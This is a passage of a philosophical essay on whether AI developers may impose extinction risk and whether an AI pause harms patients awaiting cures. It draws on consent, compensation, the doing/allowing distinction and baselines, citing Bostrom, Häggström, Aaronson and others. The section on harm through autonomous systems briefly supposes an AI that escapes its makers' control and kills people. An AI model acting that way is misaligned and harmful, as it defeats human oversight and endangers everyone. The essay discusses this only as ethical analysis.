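Hansson's test also requires that each person benefit, and a launch would not benefit anyone who could not afford the new medicine. Some people would not want the benefits Bostrom hopes for. A reader of his forum post argued that many people, religious or not, are repelled by the prospect of biological immortality and a transformed society.

Researchers at Stockholm University propose that the strength of a person's right against a risk should depend on that person's attitude to risk, which indicates how much they value what the right protects. On this view, developers would wrong a cautious parent more seriously than a dying man eager to gamble. The idea works well when people can be treated separately, as a doctor treats patients, but it is much harder to apply to an AI launch, which exposes the parent and the dying man to the same danger.

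Another reason to permit driving is that drivers put each other at risk. Hardly anyone outside a few companies exposes AI developers to a danger comparable to the one they create. The developers would also die in a catastrophe, so they are not gambling only with other people's lives. But sharing a risk does not give them the right to impose it, just as being in the car did not give the taxi driver the right to jump.

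### Compensation when nobody survives

Societies often permit a dangerous activity if whoever runs it pays for the damage. Nozick distinguishes three ways the law can treat a risky act. It can forbid the act, allow it if the actor compensates those who are harmed, or allow it if the actor compensates everyone put at risk, whether or not they are harmed.

Compensating only the people who are harmed makes no sense for extinction, because nobody would be left to pay or receive the money. The threat of a lawsuit also wouldn't deter the company as it usually does, because its owners would be dead. Compensation could work for smaller AI disasters, although the damage might easily exceed everything the company owns.

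That leaves paying people in advance for bearing the risk. If everyone asked for $1,000 per percentage point, a 5% risk would cost $5,000 a person, or $40 trillion worldwide. Many people would presumably want far more, and some would refuse at any price.

Letting developers set the payment themselves would also be unfair, for a reason Nozick identified. If someone may infringe another person's rights by paying just enough to leave that person no worse off, the infringer keeps the entire gain from the exchange. In an ordinary sale, the owner can hold out for a share of that gain.

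Developers might answer that cures and wealth would compensate people for the risk. These benefits would arrive only if AI development went well, so they would compensate people for having faced the risk but would not help them if it went wrong. Such an offer might be generous, but people should be able to refuse it.

### The Faust parameter

In *Should GPT exist?* (2023), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson defined a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest probability of existential catastrophe they would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He wrote that his own might be as high as 2%.

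Häggström treats the number more broadly, as the level of extinction risk below which Aaronson would not halt AI development. Other readers mistook it for a forecast, and Aaronson corrected them in *Why am I not terrified of AI?* (2023), where he separately estimated a 2% chance that the AI race would play a central part in human extinction. He gave a similar or higher chance that it would play a central part in saving humanity. He has since become more worried. In a later post on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he wrote that he had failed to see as far ahead as Yudkowsky and Soares, and that the least he could do was update his views.

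Häggström's main warning is about repetition. If a 2% risk is acceptable for GPT-5, it would presumably be acceptable for GPT-6 as well, and for each new model from every other company. When each of n releases carries an independent risk p, the chance of surviving them all is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If each release carries a 2% risk, humanity has an 82% chance of surviving ten releases and a 49% chance of surviving 35. To keep the total risk of 35 releases at 2%, each one could carry a risk of only about one in 1,700. All developers therefore share whatever total risk is tolerable, so no company may impose that much risk on its own.

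*On extinction risk over time and AI* argues that humanity should refuse such gambles now, because people who accept one will find reasons to accept the next, and extinction then becomes nearly certain in the long run. The post allows exceptions if AI reduces other extinction risks enough, or if the alternative is a fate worse than extinction.

The conclusion depends on the risks not shrinking. If the first release carried a 2% risk and each later release carried half the risk of the one before, the total risk would stay below 4% however many releases there were. A commenter on the post also pointed out that a successful superintelligence might make the world so safe that there would be no further gambles.

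The releases may not be independent either. If all models shared one fatal flaw or none of them had it, surviving the first release would be evidence that the rest lack it too. However, a model too weak to do much damage could have the flaw without causing a disaster, so the harmless release of GPT-5 is poor evidence that a much stronger successor would be safe. The figure of 35 releases is best read as a warning against approving models one at a time, not as a forecast.

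Aaronson's number also reflects only his own willingness to take the risk. Someone else might choose 10% or zero, and anyone who accepts a risk of extinction accepts it on behalf of everyone else too.

### Consent and the veto problem

Most of these objections would not apply if people consented, because people may accept risks that nobody could permissibly force on them. In medicine, each patient can refuse a treatment, and doing so rarely prevents others from having it. Large engineering projects do not allow this kind of individual refusal. Häggström considers geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate, perhaps the closest analogy to superhuman AI in the published literature, since it would also affect virtually everyone.

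If everyone on Earth had a veto and only one person in a billion used it, eight people could block a project for the whole world. Hansson is right, though, that a majority vote is not informed consent in the medical sense, because someone who votes against superintelligence and loses still faces the risk.

Collective consent gives people a fair share in the decision. It also at least partly removes the grievance about domination, because developers would then be acting under rules that the public could change. Häggström demands such consent for more than the risk of extinction. He expects that even if the companies succeed, they will wreak havoc in the labour market and transform the whole of society, and he thinks that doing this without clear democratic consent would also be an injustice.

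A vote on every release would be impractical and would encourage the mistake of treating each 2% risk separately. Voters or their representatives could instead set a limit on the total risk and appoint a regulator to enforce it. But nobody can yet measure the risk well enough to tell when developers have reached the limit.

### Häggström and Bostrom on consent

Häggström directs his complaint about consent mainly at Bostrom's paper on timing, and he describes the paper's argument fairly. He anticipates the defence that people misunderstand their own preferences, which really favour an early launch, so going ahead would not disrespect them. He calls this paternalism. He does not reject all paternalism, but he does reject imposing a 95% risk of killing everyone in order to offer people radical life extension. Some of Bostrom's scenarios still favour an immediate launch at that level of risk.

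Bostrom says in a footnote that people's stated preferences may differ from their interests. They may misunderstand what is good for them or give the answer that sounds respectable. But he also lists reasons that involve no mistake, such as love for a grandchild or concern for future generations, so the footnote offers little support for overruling people.

Bostrom replied on the forum that his analysis can inform the decision no matter who ought to make it. This is a good answer to the charge that his calculations are illegitimate, because without estimates like these, voters asked to approve superintelligence could hardly give informed consent.

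It is less convincing as a defence of the paper's practical advice. In the same reply, Bostrom says the main question may be how stakeholders should try to nudge the outcome. "Swift to harbor" is therefore advice that companies can follow before anyone has authorised them to proceed. Häggström suspects that Bostrom's disclaimers let him avoid responsibility for this advice. Bostrom insists that the analysis implies no particular policy, but he could easily have added that the case for speed assumes the people put at risk have consented.

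### Whether a pause needs the same consent

Critics ask who gave OpenAI the right to release its models. Aaronson replies that nobody authorised the inventors of the printing press or the car either, and asks what right anyone has to take AI away now that people have seen what it can do. The historical comparison is weak, because printers did not expect their presses to cause human extinction. His question is harder to dismiss, although a pause on new models would leave people the ones they already have.

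A pause does not automatically pass the tests for imposed risk. It lowers the danger for everyone, but a dying patient gains little from that and may lose a cure. Dying patients are therefore the people for whom a pause is most likely to fail Hansson's test and an early launch comes closest to passing it. A pause also lacks reciprocity, because these patients would wait for the sake of the young and healthy, who give up much less for them.

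Compensation works better for a pause than for AI risk, because most people would still be alive to pay and receive it. Nozick held that people who forbid a risky activity for their own safety must sometimes compensate those they restrict, such as a driver with epilepsy who is seriously disadvantaged by not being able to drive. He limited this duty to activities that are common and important in people's lives, which excluded playing Russian roulette on others and running an unusual, dangerous manufacturing process. Training the most powerful AI systems seems more like that manufacturing process than like driving, so AI companies' claim to compensation would be weak.

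Patients are in a different position, because a pause would not forbid them to do anything. Governments could still fund other medical research for them. But nobody can compensate a patient who dies waiting, just as nobody could compensate the victims of extinction.

Requiring every individual's consent would block both a pause and a launch, so only collective consent can realistically be required for either. Häggström could argue that a pause needs no separate authorisation, because it only holds developers to a condition they should have met before they started. That is persuasive for a pause just long enough to inform the public and hold a vote, because people could still approve a launch afterwards, whereas nobody would survive a failed launch to object to it.

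The argument weakens as the pause gets longer, because more of the people who would have accepted the risk will have died. A vote to extend the pause would also raise a fairness problem that a vote to launch mostly avoids. A majority that approves a launch faces the same risk of extinction as the minority, but if a healthy majority votes for another decade of delay, most of the harm falls on people who are old or ill.

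## Moral argument: whether a pause harms people or fails to help them

If voters extend a pause by ten years, the families of patients who die in that decade may accuse the voters of killing them. The voters will probably answer that disease killed the patients. The answer matters to anyone who accepts the doctrine of doing and allowing, which holds that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it. If developers would do harm and a pause would merely allow it, the developers need the stronger justification, even if the same number of people would die either way.

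### The standard cases

In *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I*, the philosopher Fiona Woollard imagines a rescue worker driving two badly injured men to hospital. A third man lies in the path of a rolling boulder, and the other two will die if the driver stops to free him. It seems permissible to drive on. In a second version, the boulder blocks the road, and the driver can reach the hospital in time only by pushing it onto the third man. That seems wrong, although in both versions one man dies and two live.

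Philippa Foot, whose 1967 article began the modern debate, distinguished doing harm from allowing it by a person's role in the chain of events that leads to the harm. She held that a person does harm by starting the chain or by keeping it going when it would otherwise have stopped. A person allows harm by removing an obstacle that would have halted the chain, or by letting it run. On her account, a pause allows harm, because disease is already running its course and the pause only keeps an obstacle out of its way.

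Warren Quinn asked instead whether a person's most direct contribution to the harm is an action or a failure to act. Passing and enforcing a law is an action, so a pause could count as doing harm on his account. Philosophers who accept the doctrine could therefore still disagree about a pause.

Quinn also tried to explain why the distinction matters. He argued that if others were allowed to kill a man whenever they stood to gain more than he would lose, the man's body would belong to the community and not to him. Frances Howard-Snyder objected that this shows people need some special protection, but not why the protection should be against doing harm in particular. Woollard answers that people's bodies and belongings are their own only if others may not damage them and are not entitled to demand their use whenever they need them.

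Doing harm is harder to justify than failing to help, but an unjustified harm is not necessarily worse than an unjustified failure to help. In Quinn's example, police can justify searching someone's home more easily than a neighbour can, but an unjustified police raid is at least as bad as an unjustified break-in. Likewise, an unjustified pause could be a grave wrong even if pauses are generally easier to justify than imposing AI risk.

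### Objections to the distinction

James Rachels argued against the doctrine with two cases. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones plans to do the same, but finds the boy already unconscious under the water and lets him die. Jones seems no better than Smith, so Rachels concluded that killing is in itself no worse than letting die. In *Killing and Starving to Death*, he adds that the intuition that killing is worse may reflect prejudice, selfishness or upbringing. Psychologists use the term "omission bias" for an unjustified preference for letting harm happen over causing it.

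If Rachels is right, a patient who loses a 5% chance of survival because of a pause has as strong a complaint as someone exposed to a 5% risk of death from AI. Which imposition is more objectionable then depends only on the size of the losses, as it does in Bostrom's models.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* sets out several replies available to defenders of the doctrine. Frances Kamm thinks that if either man's death would bring the boy back to life, others could permissibly kill Smith but not Jones, so the cases are not equivalent. Shelly Kagan, who rejects the doctrine, doubts Rachels's inference because a factor may make no difference in one pair of cases and a large difference in another.

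Kagan's own objection is that nobody can define the distinction in a way that both fits ordinary judgement and identifies something morally important. One possible test is whether the victim would have been better off if the agent had never existed. Kagan imagines a prince who squanders his inheritance and starves after his elder brother, the king, refuses him food. Without the king, the prince would have inherited the throne, so the test implies that the king harmed him, when the king only let him starve. Woollard accepts that such tests fail, but thinks the tests are at fault, not the distinction. The disagreement between Foot and Quinn about barriers suggests that Kagan's worry is serious for borderline cases such as a pause.

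### Blocking someone else's rescue

A government that pauses AI declines to cure people and also stops others who would have tried. In *Killing, letting die, and withdrawing aid*, McMahan (1993) studied a related problem, the removal of help that someone has already provided.

In McMahan's main example, a person jumps from a burning building and a firefighter puts a net underneath. If the person's enemy takes the net away, the enemy kills the person. If the firefighter moves it to catch two other people, the firefighter only lets the first person die. McMahan's explanation is that withdrawing aid counts as letting die only if the agent provided it and it either isn't working yet or needs more effort from the agent.

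A company that shelves its own medical AI clearly meets this condition, but a government that stops the company does not, because the aid is not the government's own. Another of McMahan's cases suggests that the test can apply even to cures that have not arrived. A man learns that his accountant has misunderstood him and is about to give a tenth of the man's income to save people in a poor village. If he phones to cancel the gift, he lets the villagers die. If a stranger cancelled it, the villagers would have a much stronger complaint, even though the money had never reached them.

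The comparison with the enemy is still unfair to pause advocates, because the enemy wants the victim dead. Samuel Rickless argues that this malice distorts people's judgement of the case. In his view, a passer-by who moved the net to save five people would only be letting one die. Pause advocates also mean to save lives, so the passer-by is the better comparison.

Other philosophers think that blocking a rescue belongs in its own category. Hanser (1999), in *Killing, Letting Die and Preventing People From Being Saved*, calls it a kind of doing harm that infringes the victim's right against interference, but considers it morally equivalent to letting die. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he makes an exception when the resources the victim needs do not belong to the person who withholds them, in which case he thinks blocking the rescue is worse than letting die. Governments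 do not own the companies' computers, so the exception would apply to a pause.

Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland place removing a barrier to harm between doing harm and merely allowing it. They think people should give up more to avoid removing such a barrier than to avoid merely allowing harm, but less than to avoid doing harm. This middle category fits a pause better than the other two, because the disease would kill on its own, but the government would have made a rescue less likely.

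### The surgeon, the scientist and the factory

Two readers argued about the same problem in 2026 under the forum version of Bostrom's paper on timing. An opponent of pausing had written that a pause would probably do grave harm to billions of living people. The opponent added that someone who stopped a cancer cure from arriving in time would have harmed the patient, even if they called the loss a "foregone benefit".

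A defender of regulation answered that patients sue a factory whose carcinogen gave them cancer, but not a scientist who retires a year short of discovering the cure or an agency that refuses a grant. In the defender's view, only the factory has harmed them.

The opponent then imagined someone holding a gun to a surgeon's head to prevent a life-saving operation. The gunman harms the patient, and a government that forcibly stopped AI companies from speeding up medicine would harm patients in the same way. A scientist who chooses to retire is different because nobody is blocking anything.

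The defender agreed about the gunman but denied that force was what mattered. A surgeon who abandons a patient on the operating table also does harm, without forcing anyone. Forcing a scientist to retire harms the scientist, but people who might have benefited from later discoveries cannot sue. The opponent asked why lawsuits were relevant, since a death is worth preventing whether or not anyone is liable for it.

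The defender later conceded that people who die suffer a harm, but said the claim was that the disease is responsible for it, not the person who slowed the research. The defender still objected to the phrase "cause grave harm" because it places a heavier burden on supporters of regulation before anyone has shown that they deserve it. The defender noted that Bostrom writes of the "cost" of delay instead.

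The concession was right, but blaming the disease does not distinguish the scientist's case from the surgeon's. A disease also kills the gunman's victim, and the defender had already agreed that the gunman does harm. The difference is that the surgeon has a particular patient and a technique known to work, whereas the scientist has no patient yet and may never find the cure. An AI pause uses force, as the gunman does, but it blocks something closer to the scientist's unfinished research.

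Lawsuits also support the defender less than the exchange suggests. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, anyone who intentionally prevents a third person from giving necessary aid can be liable for the resulting physical harm. The plaintiff in *Riggs v. Colis* relied on this rule against a man who had drawn a knife, but the man said he had acted in self-defence, not to prevent a rescue. The rule also came up in *Barnes v. Dungan et al* (1999), where the complaint accused the defendants of stopping a co-worker from giving CPR. New York's Appellate Division remarked that no court in the state had faced the issue directly. Both cases concerned help that someone could have given on the spot.

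### Claims to a cure nobody has invented

The defender of regulation wrote that people have no legal or moral right to the results of scientists' work, unless public money has already paid for it. The California Supreme Court considered a similar question on 3 August 2026. Patients who took an HIV drug made by Gilead Sciences said it had injured their kidneys, bones or teeth. Gilead had started testing an alternative, stopped in 2004, resumed in 2010 and obtained approval in 2015. The patients believed the alternative could have been on sale by 2006 and that Gilead had held it back for profit. Gilead denied this and disputed that it knew the alternative was safer.

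Justice Groban's opinion in *Gilead Tenofovir Cases* (2026) held that manufacturers owe patients no duty of care over delays to a drug that has not yet gone through large-scale human trials or received approval. Any harm from the delay would depend on uncertain scientific results and on decisions by people outside the company. Groban cited official estimates that about 70% of drugs pass the first phase of human testing, 33% of those pass the second and 25–30% of those pass the third. About 6% of drugs that enter human trials therefore pass all three. The six-to-one ruling ended thousands of claims, according to Fierce Pharma's *Drugmakers don't have 'duty to innovate', California court rules*.

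Patients waiting for superintelligence are waiting for something even less developed than Gilead's drug. Gilead had a molecule and had already compared it with the older drug in a trial of 30 people. Neither superintelligence nor the cures it might design exist.

However, Gilead held back its own drug, whereas a government imposing a pause would be stopping other people's work. A hungry man has no right to a stranger's sandwich, but if the stranger offers it and someone else knocks it away, he can complain. Similarly, patients can object to someone who blocks a cure even if they have no right to it. The judges also worried that liability would discourage drug research, which is a poor reason to excuse a government for halting research.

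The uncertainty weakens the patients' complaint but doesn't remove it. Matthew Barnett's *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* (2026) bases its case for speed largely on the medical and economic benefits he expects for billions of living people. Cures and an AI catastrophe both depend on unknown scientific facts and on other people's decisions, so a critic who discounts the cures as speculative should discount the catastrophe too.

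### Aid that endangers bystanders

Some rescues are wrong even when they would certainly work. *Doing, Allowing, and the State* discusses a driver who can save five drowning people only by fatally running over a man lying in the road with a broken leg. The driver must not do it. If a police officer blocks the car, the officer stops the driver from saving five lives but does not wrong the five, because they had no claim to a rescue that would kill someone else.

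One forum reply to the cancer example raised the same reservation, that preventing a cure is harmful only if developing it would not seriously endanger others. The opponent of pausing conceded that the case for acceleration depends largely on the risk being low.

Given that concession, much of the argument again depends on whether developers may impose the risk at all. A pause resembles the officer blocking the car if they may not, but is closer to the gunman in the operating theatre if they may.

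But the driver is certain to kill the man in the road, whereas most rescues that endanger bystanders only put them at risk. An ambulance that runs a red light puts people at the junction in slight danger, and an officer who stopped it for that reason would do something terrible to the patient inside. A 5% risk to everyone alive, the median estimate in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, is much too large to compare with the ambulance's, though a risk of one in a billion might be small enough. The man in the road also gains nothing from the rescue, whereas many of the people whom AI endangers might one day need its cures.

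This defence applies only to aid that is dangerous. A government could stop companies from training the most powerful systems while leaving narrower medical AI alone. If it also stopped harmless drug-discovery software, patients waiting for new drugs would have much the same complaint as the surgeon's patient.

### A legislature's choice

Some legal theorists think that the distinction between doing and allowing does not apply to governments. Cass Sunstein and Adrian Vermeule argue that if executions deterred murders, a state that refused to execute anyone would be as causally involved in the extra murders as it would be in an execution. By the same reasoning, a government would be fully involved in any catastrophe if it declined to pause AI, and in the deaths from delayed cures if it paused.

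*Doing, Allowing, and the State* answers that governments are always active, whichever policy they choose, but that only some policies involve doing something terrible to particular people. A police officer on duty may not run over the injured man any more than a private driver may. Governments have special duties to help their citizens, but also special duties not to harm them, so the balance between the two stays roughly the same as it is for private individuals.

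This defence of the doctrine is awkward for pause advocates because it includes the claim that a state does not authorise an action merely by failing to prohibit it. A legislature would then be allowing developers to endanger people if it left them alone, but blocking aid if it enacted a pause. On Barry and Øverland's ranking, blocking aid needs the stronger reason. The doctrine therefore counts heavily against the developers, but also slightly against a legislature that stops them, unless the risk is so high that nobody may provide aid in that way. A legislator could consistently believe that developers are doing something worse than a pause would be, and still need a good reason to vote for the pause.

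### The developers' own complaint

A gunman who stops a surgeon from saving a patient wrongs them both, but their complaints are separate. If he instead paid the surgeon to go on holiday, the surgeon would have no complaint, but the patient would still die. Conversely, a ban on research that would never have helped anyone would coerce the researchers without depriving patients of anything. Opponents of a pause therefore cannot use the coercion of developers to show that patients suffer a greater loss.

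Developers have their own complaint, which is that a pause interferes with their work and property. Foot thought rights against interference are usually stronger than rights to assistance. Quinn held that something belongs to a person only if that person's say over it can override the greater needs of others. A pause would override companies' say over their computers and researchers' say over their work.

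This complaint is real but limited. *Doing, Allowing, and the State* points out that the extra moral weight on doing harm usually protects interests such as life and bodily integrity, not every interest. A company that cannot train a larger model loses time and money. Woollard's account of ownership also protects people's bodies from harm by others, so developers who rely on it to protect their data centres cannot ignore what it implies for everyone else's lives.

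Enforcing a pause could threaten liberty more than the prohibition itself. If governments had to monitor private computing to make a pause work, they might end up watching people who have nothing to do with advanced AI. Those people would have a complaint even if the companies had agreed to stop. Their complaint would be a reason to choose less intrusive enforcement, but it would not change what patients lose from the delay.

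### Harm through a system that acts by itself

In the catastrophes that worry researchers most, an AI system kills people against its makers' wishes. The makers might say that they only allowed the deaths or created a risk of them.

Quinn's account makes the first defence difficult. He imagined a train passenger who sees someone tied to the tracks and could stop the train in time, but doesn't because he wants to reach his destination. Quinn thought that this passenger kills the person, because the train counts as his agent. If the passenger had some other reason for not stopping the train, and would not have minded someone else stopping it, he would only be letting the person die. A company that keeps a dangerous model running because it wants the revenue is like the passenger who wants to reach his destination.

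A system that has escaped control no longer serves its makers' purposes, so the comparison with the train fails. On Foot's account, the makers are still responsible for the harm it does, because they started the chain of events by building it, just as someone who releases a tiger in a crowded street is responsible for the injuries it causes.

The makers' responsibility is less clear if another person intervenes, for example a terrorist who uses a model to design a weapon. Philosophers have not settled whether an AI system could also count as an intervening agent. Kamm thinks machines can violate a victim's moral status just as people can. Woollard argues that the responsibility of designers and users depends partly on norms that society has yet to establish. But it would be odd if making a system more independent reduced its makers' responsibility, since that independence is part of what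 makes it dangerous.

A developer might also argue that a rival would have built the same system anyway. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Howard-Snyder's example of an SS officer who tortures a prisoner to death. If the officer had stayed at home, a colleague would have done the same. The officer made no difference to whether the prisoner died, but he still killed him. Similarly, a rival's existence may affect whether it is useful for one company to stop, but it does not turn harm the company does into harm it merely allows.

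The second defence, that developers have only created a risk, is correct only until something goes wrong. Harm can be something a person does even if it was not certain in advance. For example, a poisoner whose method has a 20% chance of failing still kills the victim if it works.

Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill think the doctrine would rule out too much. Almost anything a person does could lead to unforeseeable deaths in the distant future, so a strict rule against doing harm would require everyone to do as little as possible. The same actions could also lead to unforeseeable benefits, but Mogensen and MacAskill argue that this doesn't solve the problem, because doing good has no special moral weight to match that of doing harm (Woollard, Howard-Snyder and Unruh 2025, *Notes to Doing vs. Allowing Harm*). If they are right, AI developers cannot simply offset the deaths they would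 cause with the cures they would provide.

Charlotte Unruh's answer is to consider whether an action increases anyone's risk of harm, judged in advance. A trip to the shops does not noticeably increase anyone's risk, so the stricter standard does not apply to it. Training superintelligence does increase it, if its builders' own estimates are roughly right. It is less clear whether a launch increases the risk to a gravely ill patient, because her overall chance of dying soon might fall afterwards, and the answer depends on the choice of baseline.

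Developers would have a further duty once a dangerous system was in use. The philosopher Jason Hanna imagines someone who has poisoned a teapot and can either warn the person about to drink from it or save five strangers from drowning. He thinks the poisoner must give the warning. Similarly, a company that discovered a lethal fault in its model would have to withdraw it, even if the model was saving somewhat more lives than it threatened.

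### How much the distinction can justify

Suppose that a five-year pause would lower a woman's chance of dying in an AI catastrophe by five percentage points, but would also remove a ten percent chance that AI would cure her fatal illness in time. If only her survival matters, the pause is bad for her. It is easier to justify than the AI risk only if causing her death counts morally more than twice as much as blocking a cure that would have saved her.

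That is a plausible ratio. The driver's case implies that killing one person is worse than failing to save five, and blocking a rescue seems to lie between killing and failing to save. But if the pause removed a 50-point chance of a cure, the ratio would have to be more than ten, which is much harder to defend for a blocked rescue. McMahan himself found it hard to believe that the way someone acts on a single occasion could matter more than an entire human life. Kagan and Kamm would also question using a fixed ratio, since they think the same moral factor can matter more in some situations than in others.

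Quinn's reasoning also makes the ratio depend on what people want. The right against harm, as he understands it, protects a person's say over their own life, so a dying man who welcomes the gamble has given up his objection to the AI risk and can object only to the pause that blocks his cure. His healthy granddaughter has not accepted the risk and would lose little from a short pause. In her case, the developers' conduct is harder to justify than a pause, even without the distinction between doing and allowing. The distinction matters most for people who have not accepted the risk and would lose only moderately more from a pause than they would gain.

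## Moral argument: whether not building AI is a neutral default

Saying that AI developers add a danger, or that a pause takes something away, means comparing the world with one in which everybody left things alone. It is hard to say which world that is. Suppose a company has half built a dam above a town. The finished dam would power the local hospital, but it might burst. Leaving things alone could mean leaving the valley without a dam or letting the builders finish it. The answer could also depend on who has rights over the river.

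In the AI debate, the baseline could be the world as it is now, the course events would take without new intervention, or the situation people are entitled to.

### The world as it is now

No company has yet built superintelligence, so building it would change the present world, whereas a pause would leave people with the medicine, AI models and dangers they already have. Häggström's complaint fits this use of the present as the baseline. Häggström, who is 58, writes in his reply to Bostrom that his chances of living to 65 depend partly on Amodei's influence on the AI race. A Swedish man of 58 will very probably reach 65 without superintelligence, so the present looks fairly safe to him, but it looks much less safe to a woman of the same age with pancreatic cancer.

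Her illness also shows why the baseline cannot simply be people's present condition. If it were, a pause during which her tumour grew would leave her worse off than the baseline, just as a catastrophe would. Defenders of this baseline therefore have to include what would happen to people without superintelligence, which they can only predict.

If the baseline is the present state of affairs, it also changes whenever a company releases a product. In 2020, releasing a public chatbot as capable as ChatGPT would have been a departure from the baseline, but by 2026 taking it away would have been one. It would be strange if a company could improve its moral position by rushing to release a model before a law forbade it.

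Enforcing a pause might change the present too. Constantin (2026), in *DealBook AGI panel*, reports that the safety researcher Dan Hendrycks called for a pause and that the entrepreneur Max Hodak objected that a training ban would mean "an exhaustive surveillance state". That seems exaggerated for a short pause. Carlsmith observes that the most advanced AI depends on large amounts of computing power from a very specific supply chain, which gives governments something to control. Hodak's warning would be more realistic for a halt lasting decades, because cheaper computing might eventually let small groups train dangerous models. A long pause would therefore be less like leaving the world as it is than a short one.

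### The course events would take

Companies are already training stronger models, so if the baseline is what will happen without new intervention, the AI race is the default and a pause interrupts it. This baseline fits many ordinary judgements about harm. For example, someone who steals a parcel in transit harms the customer, who never had it but would have received it.

The fact that companies will keep racing to build AI unless someone stops them does not show that they are entitled to. If a man robs the same shop every Friday, next Friday's robbery is the expected course of events. A police officer who stops him is intervening, but the robber has no legitimate complaint about his lost income.

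The baseline also lets each company use the others as an excuse. In *Three Points About AI Safety* (2026), a post sponsored by the AI company Mechanize, Decker argues that if the leading companies paused now, the trailing ones would catch up and take more risks. If so, a leading company that carries on imposes almost no additional risk, because people would face the danger anyway. Every company in the race could say this about its rivals, so the baseline would imply that no company imposes the risk, although they plainly create it together.

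What will happen also depends on what people expect of each other. In Carlsmith's example, a country expects a 50% chance of extinction if it builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if both go slowly. If the country expects its rival to rush, it has a reason to rush too. But if the rival is going slowly, rushing raises the risk from 10% to 50%, and winning may not be worth the added risk.

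Racing and restraint can therefore both be stable, because neither country gains by changing course alone. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only together and who settle for hares if they expect the others to desert. Carlsmith warns that a country that doubts the danger might rush regardless. Even so, a government deciding whether to pause also shapes what its rival expects, so it cannot treat the race as a fixed baseline for judging its own policy.

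Governments also affect the pace of AI through laws passed for other reasons. Bostrom mentions chip export restrictions, taxes on data centres and laws that make it harder to lay off workers. Avoiding new interventions would therefore preserve the speed that existing rules happen to produce, which nobody chose for its neutrality.

### What people are entitled to

The robber has no complaint because the money belongs to the shopkeeper. This suggests comparing both AI development and a pause with a baseline in which everyone has what they are entitled to. If people have a right not to face a serious risk they have not agreed to, developers depart from that baseline and a pause restores it. But if companies are entitled to train whatever they like on their own computers, and patients are entitled to accept help from anyone willing to give it, a pause departs from the baseline.

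This baseline is the best of the three for deciding who wrongs whom, because it concerns what people may demand of one another. But it can't independently support either side. Developers who call a pause an intrusion because companies have a right to build are assuming the point in dispute, and so are campaigners who call the launch an intrusion because the public has a right to refuse.

The answer depends on the reasons for each right. A company's claim that it may build a system without asking anyone weakens as the danger grows, so whether not building AI counts as the default may depend on the size of the risk.

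### Whether any option is safe

Bostrom objects to treating a world without superintelligence as safe. Besides disease and ageing, he points to threats to humanity's survival, which he expects to grow as new technologies appear. He cites a 2020 model by Leopold Aschenbrenner in which humanity is passing through a dangerous period, when it can make things that could destroy it but is too poor to pay for much protection. In that model, faster growth can improve humanity's long-run chances of survival, even if it raises the risk at first, because it shortens the dangerous period.

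The size of this effect depends on how long the pause lasts. If dangers other than AI carried an extinction risk of 0.1% a year, a 50-year pause would expose humanity to a total risk of about 5%, equal to the median estimate of AI risk in the 2023 survey. A one-year pause would add only 0.1 percentage points. These risks count against a pause only to the extent that superintelligence would have removed them.

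Bostrom is right that people who decline the gamble of building AI can't keep what they have indefinitely, but that doesn't make the two paths morally alike. Suppose a climber is stranded on a ledge and will probably freeze overnight. A stranger could swing her to a safer ledge, with a one-in-five chance that she falls. Neither option is safe, but the stranger still has to ask her. If he swings her without asking and she falls, he can't excuse himself by saying that the cold might have killed her.

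If the climber were unconscious, the cold would still give the stranger a strong reason to act, but he would have no excuse for moving someone who was warm and secure. Similarly, the dangers of ordinary life can make AI risk easier to justify. But a danger that a company adds is still different from one that people already face, and the public, unlike the unconscious climber, can be asked for consent.

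### Permitting as a policy

In *Is Capital Punishment Morally Required?*, Sunstein and Vermeule deny that a state can avoid responsibility by not executing murderers, a defence similar to one a legislature might offer for leaving AI alone. They assume for the sake of argument that the death penalty deters murder. The studies they cite include estimates that each execution prevents three to eighteen murders, although one critic found that the evidence weakened severely when he left out Texas.

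Sunstein and Vermeule argue that if the death penalty deters murder, a state without it is responsible for the extra murders, because they consider government a distinctive kind of moral agent. Unlike a private citizen, who may have nothing to do with a murder across town, a government decides which killings to forbid and how hard to try to prevent them.

They say their objection has implications for many other areas of law, and it applies easily to AI. If a state permits the training of superintelligence, its courts enforce the companies' contracts and its police protect their data centres. If it has the power to stop them, it can't truthfully say it stayed out.

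In the main reply, *No, Capital Punishment is Not Morally Required* (2005), the legal scholar Carol Steiker accepts that governments have special moral duties but denies that a murder the state failed to deter is therefore equivalent to an execution. An execution is a purposeful killing, which Steiker regards as a distinct wrong. *Killing in Good Conscience* adds that the logic of Sunstein and Vermeule would justify any injustice by the state that was expected to prevent a greater amount of injustice, such as a court convicting a man it knew to be innocent in order to calm a murderous mob.

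These replies are strong in the debate about executions, but they are a weaker defense of a legislature that ignores AI. Neither permitting development nor ordering a pause would be deliberate killing, so a rule against deliberate killing by the state gives no reason to prefer either policy. In this respect, the claim that governments are responsible for what they permit is more convincing for AI than for the death penalty.

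However, a government's responsibility for both policies does not make them equally bad. The argument also concerns only governments, so it doesn't help developers justify their own actions. And it applies only where a government has a real choice, whereas a small country with no AI companies can't stop superintelligence by forbidding it.

### What people can undo

Pause advocates have another argument that doesn't assume not building AI is a neutral default. If a pause turns out to be a mistake, people can lift it, but nobody can reverse extinction. Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open until more is known "option value."

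The benefit of delay can be very large. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, the safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) estimates that there is about a 50% chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone. Suppose that figure is right and that five years of research would reveal whether a particular system was deadly. Launching it now would carry a 50% chance of killing everyone. Waiting five years and launching it only if it was safe would mean that the system killed nobody, though at most about 4% of people now alive would die during the delay.

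All of that benefit comes from learning something. If five years of research revealed nothing and made the system no safer, everyone who hadn't died in the meantime would face the same gamble. Irving's title warns that the answers may not arrive until it is too late. That is a good reason to fear launching, but it also makes waiting less useful unless researchers find ways to get the answers earlier.

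A pause is also reversible only for humanity as a whole, since a patient who dies in its third year gains nothing when governments lift it in the fifth. Both a pause and AI development can permanently harm individuals, but people would survive a mistaken pause and could change course, whereas an AI catastrophe might leave no one to do so. That difference strongly favours a pause from the point of view of humanity's future, though the patient can fairly reply that other people receive the benefit.

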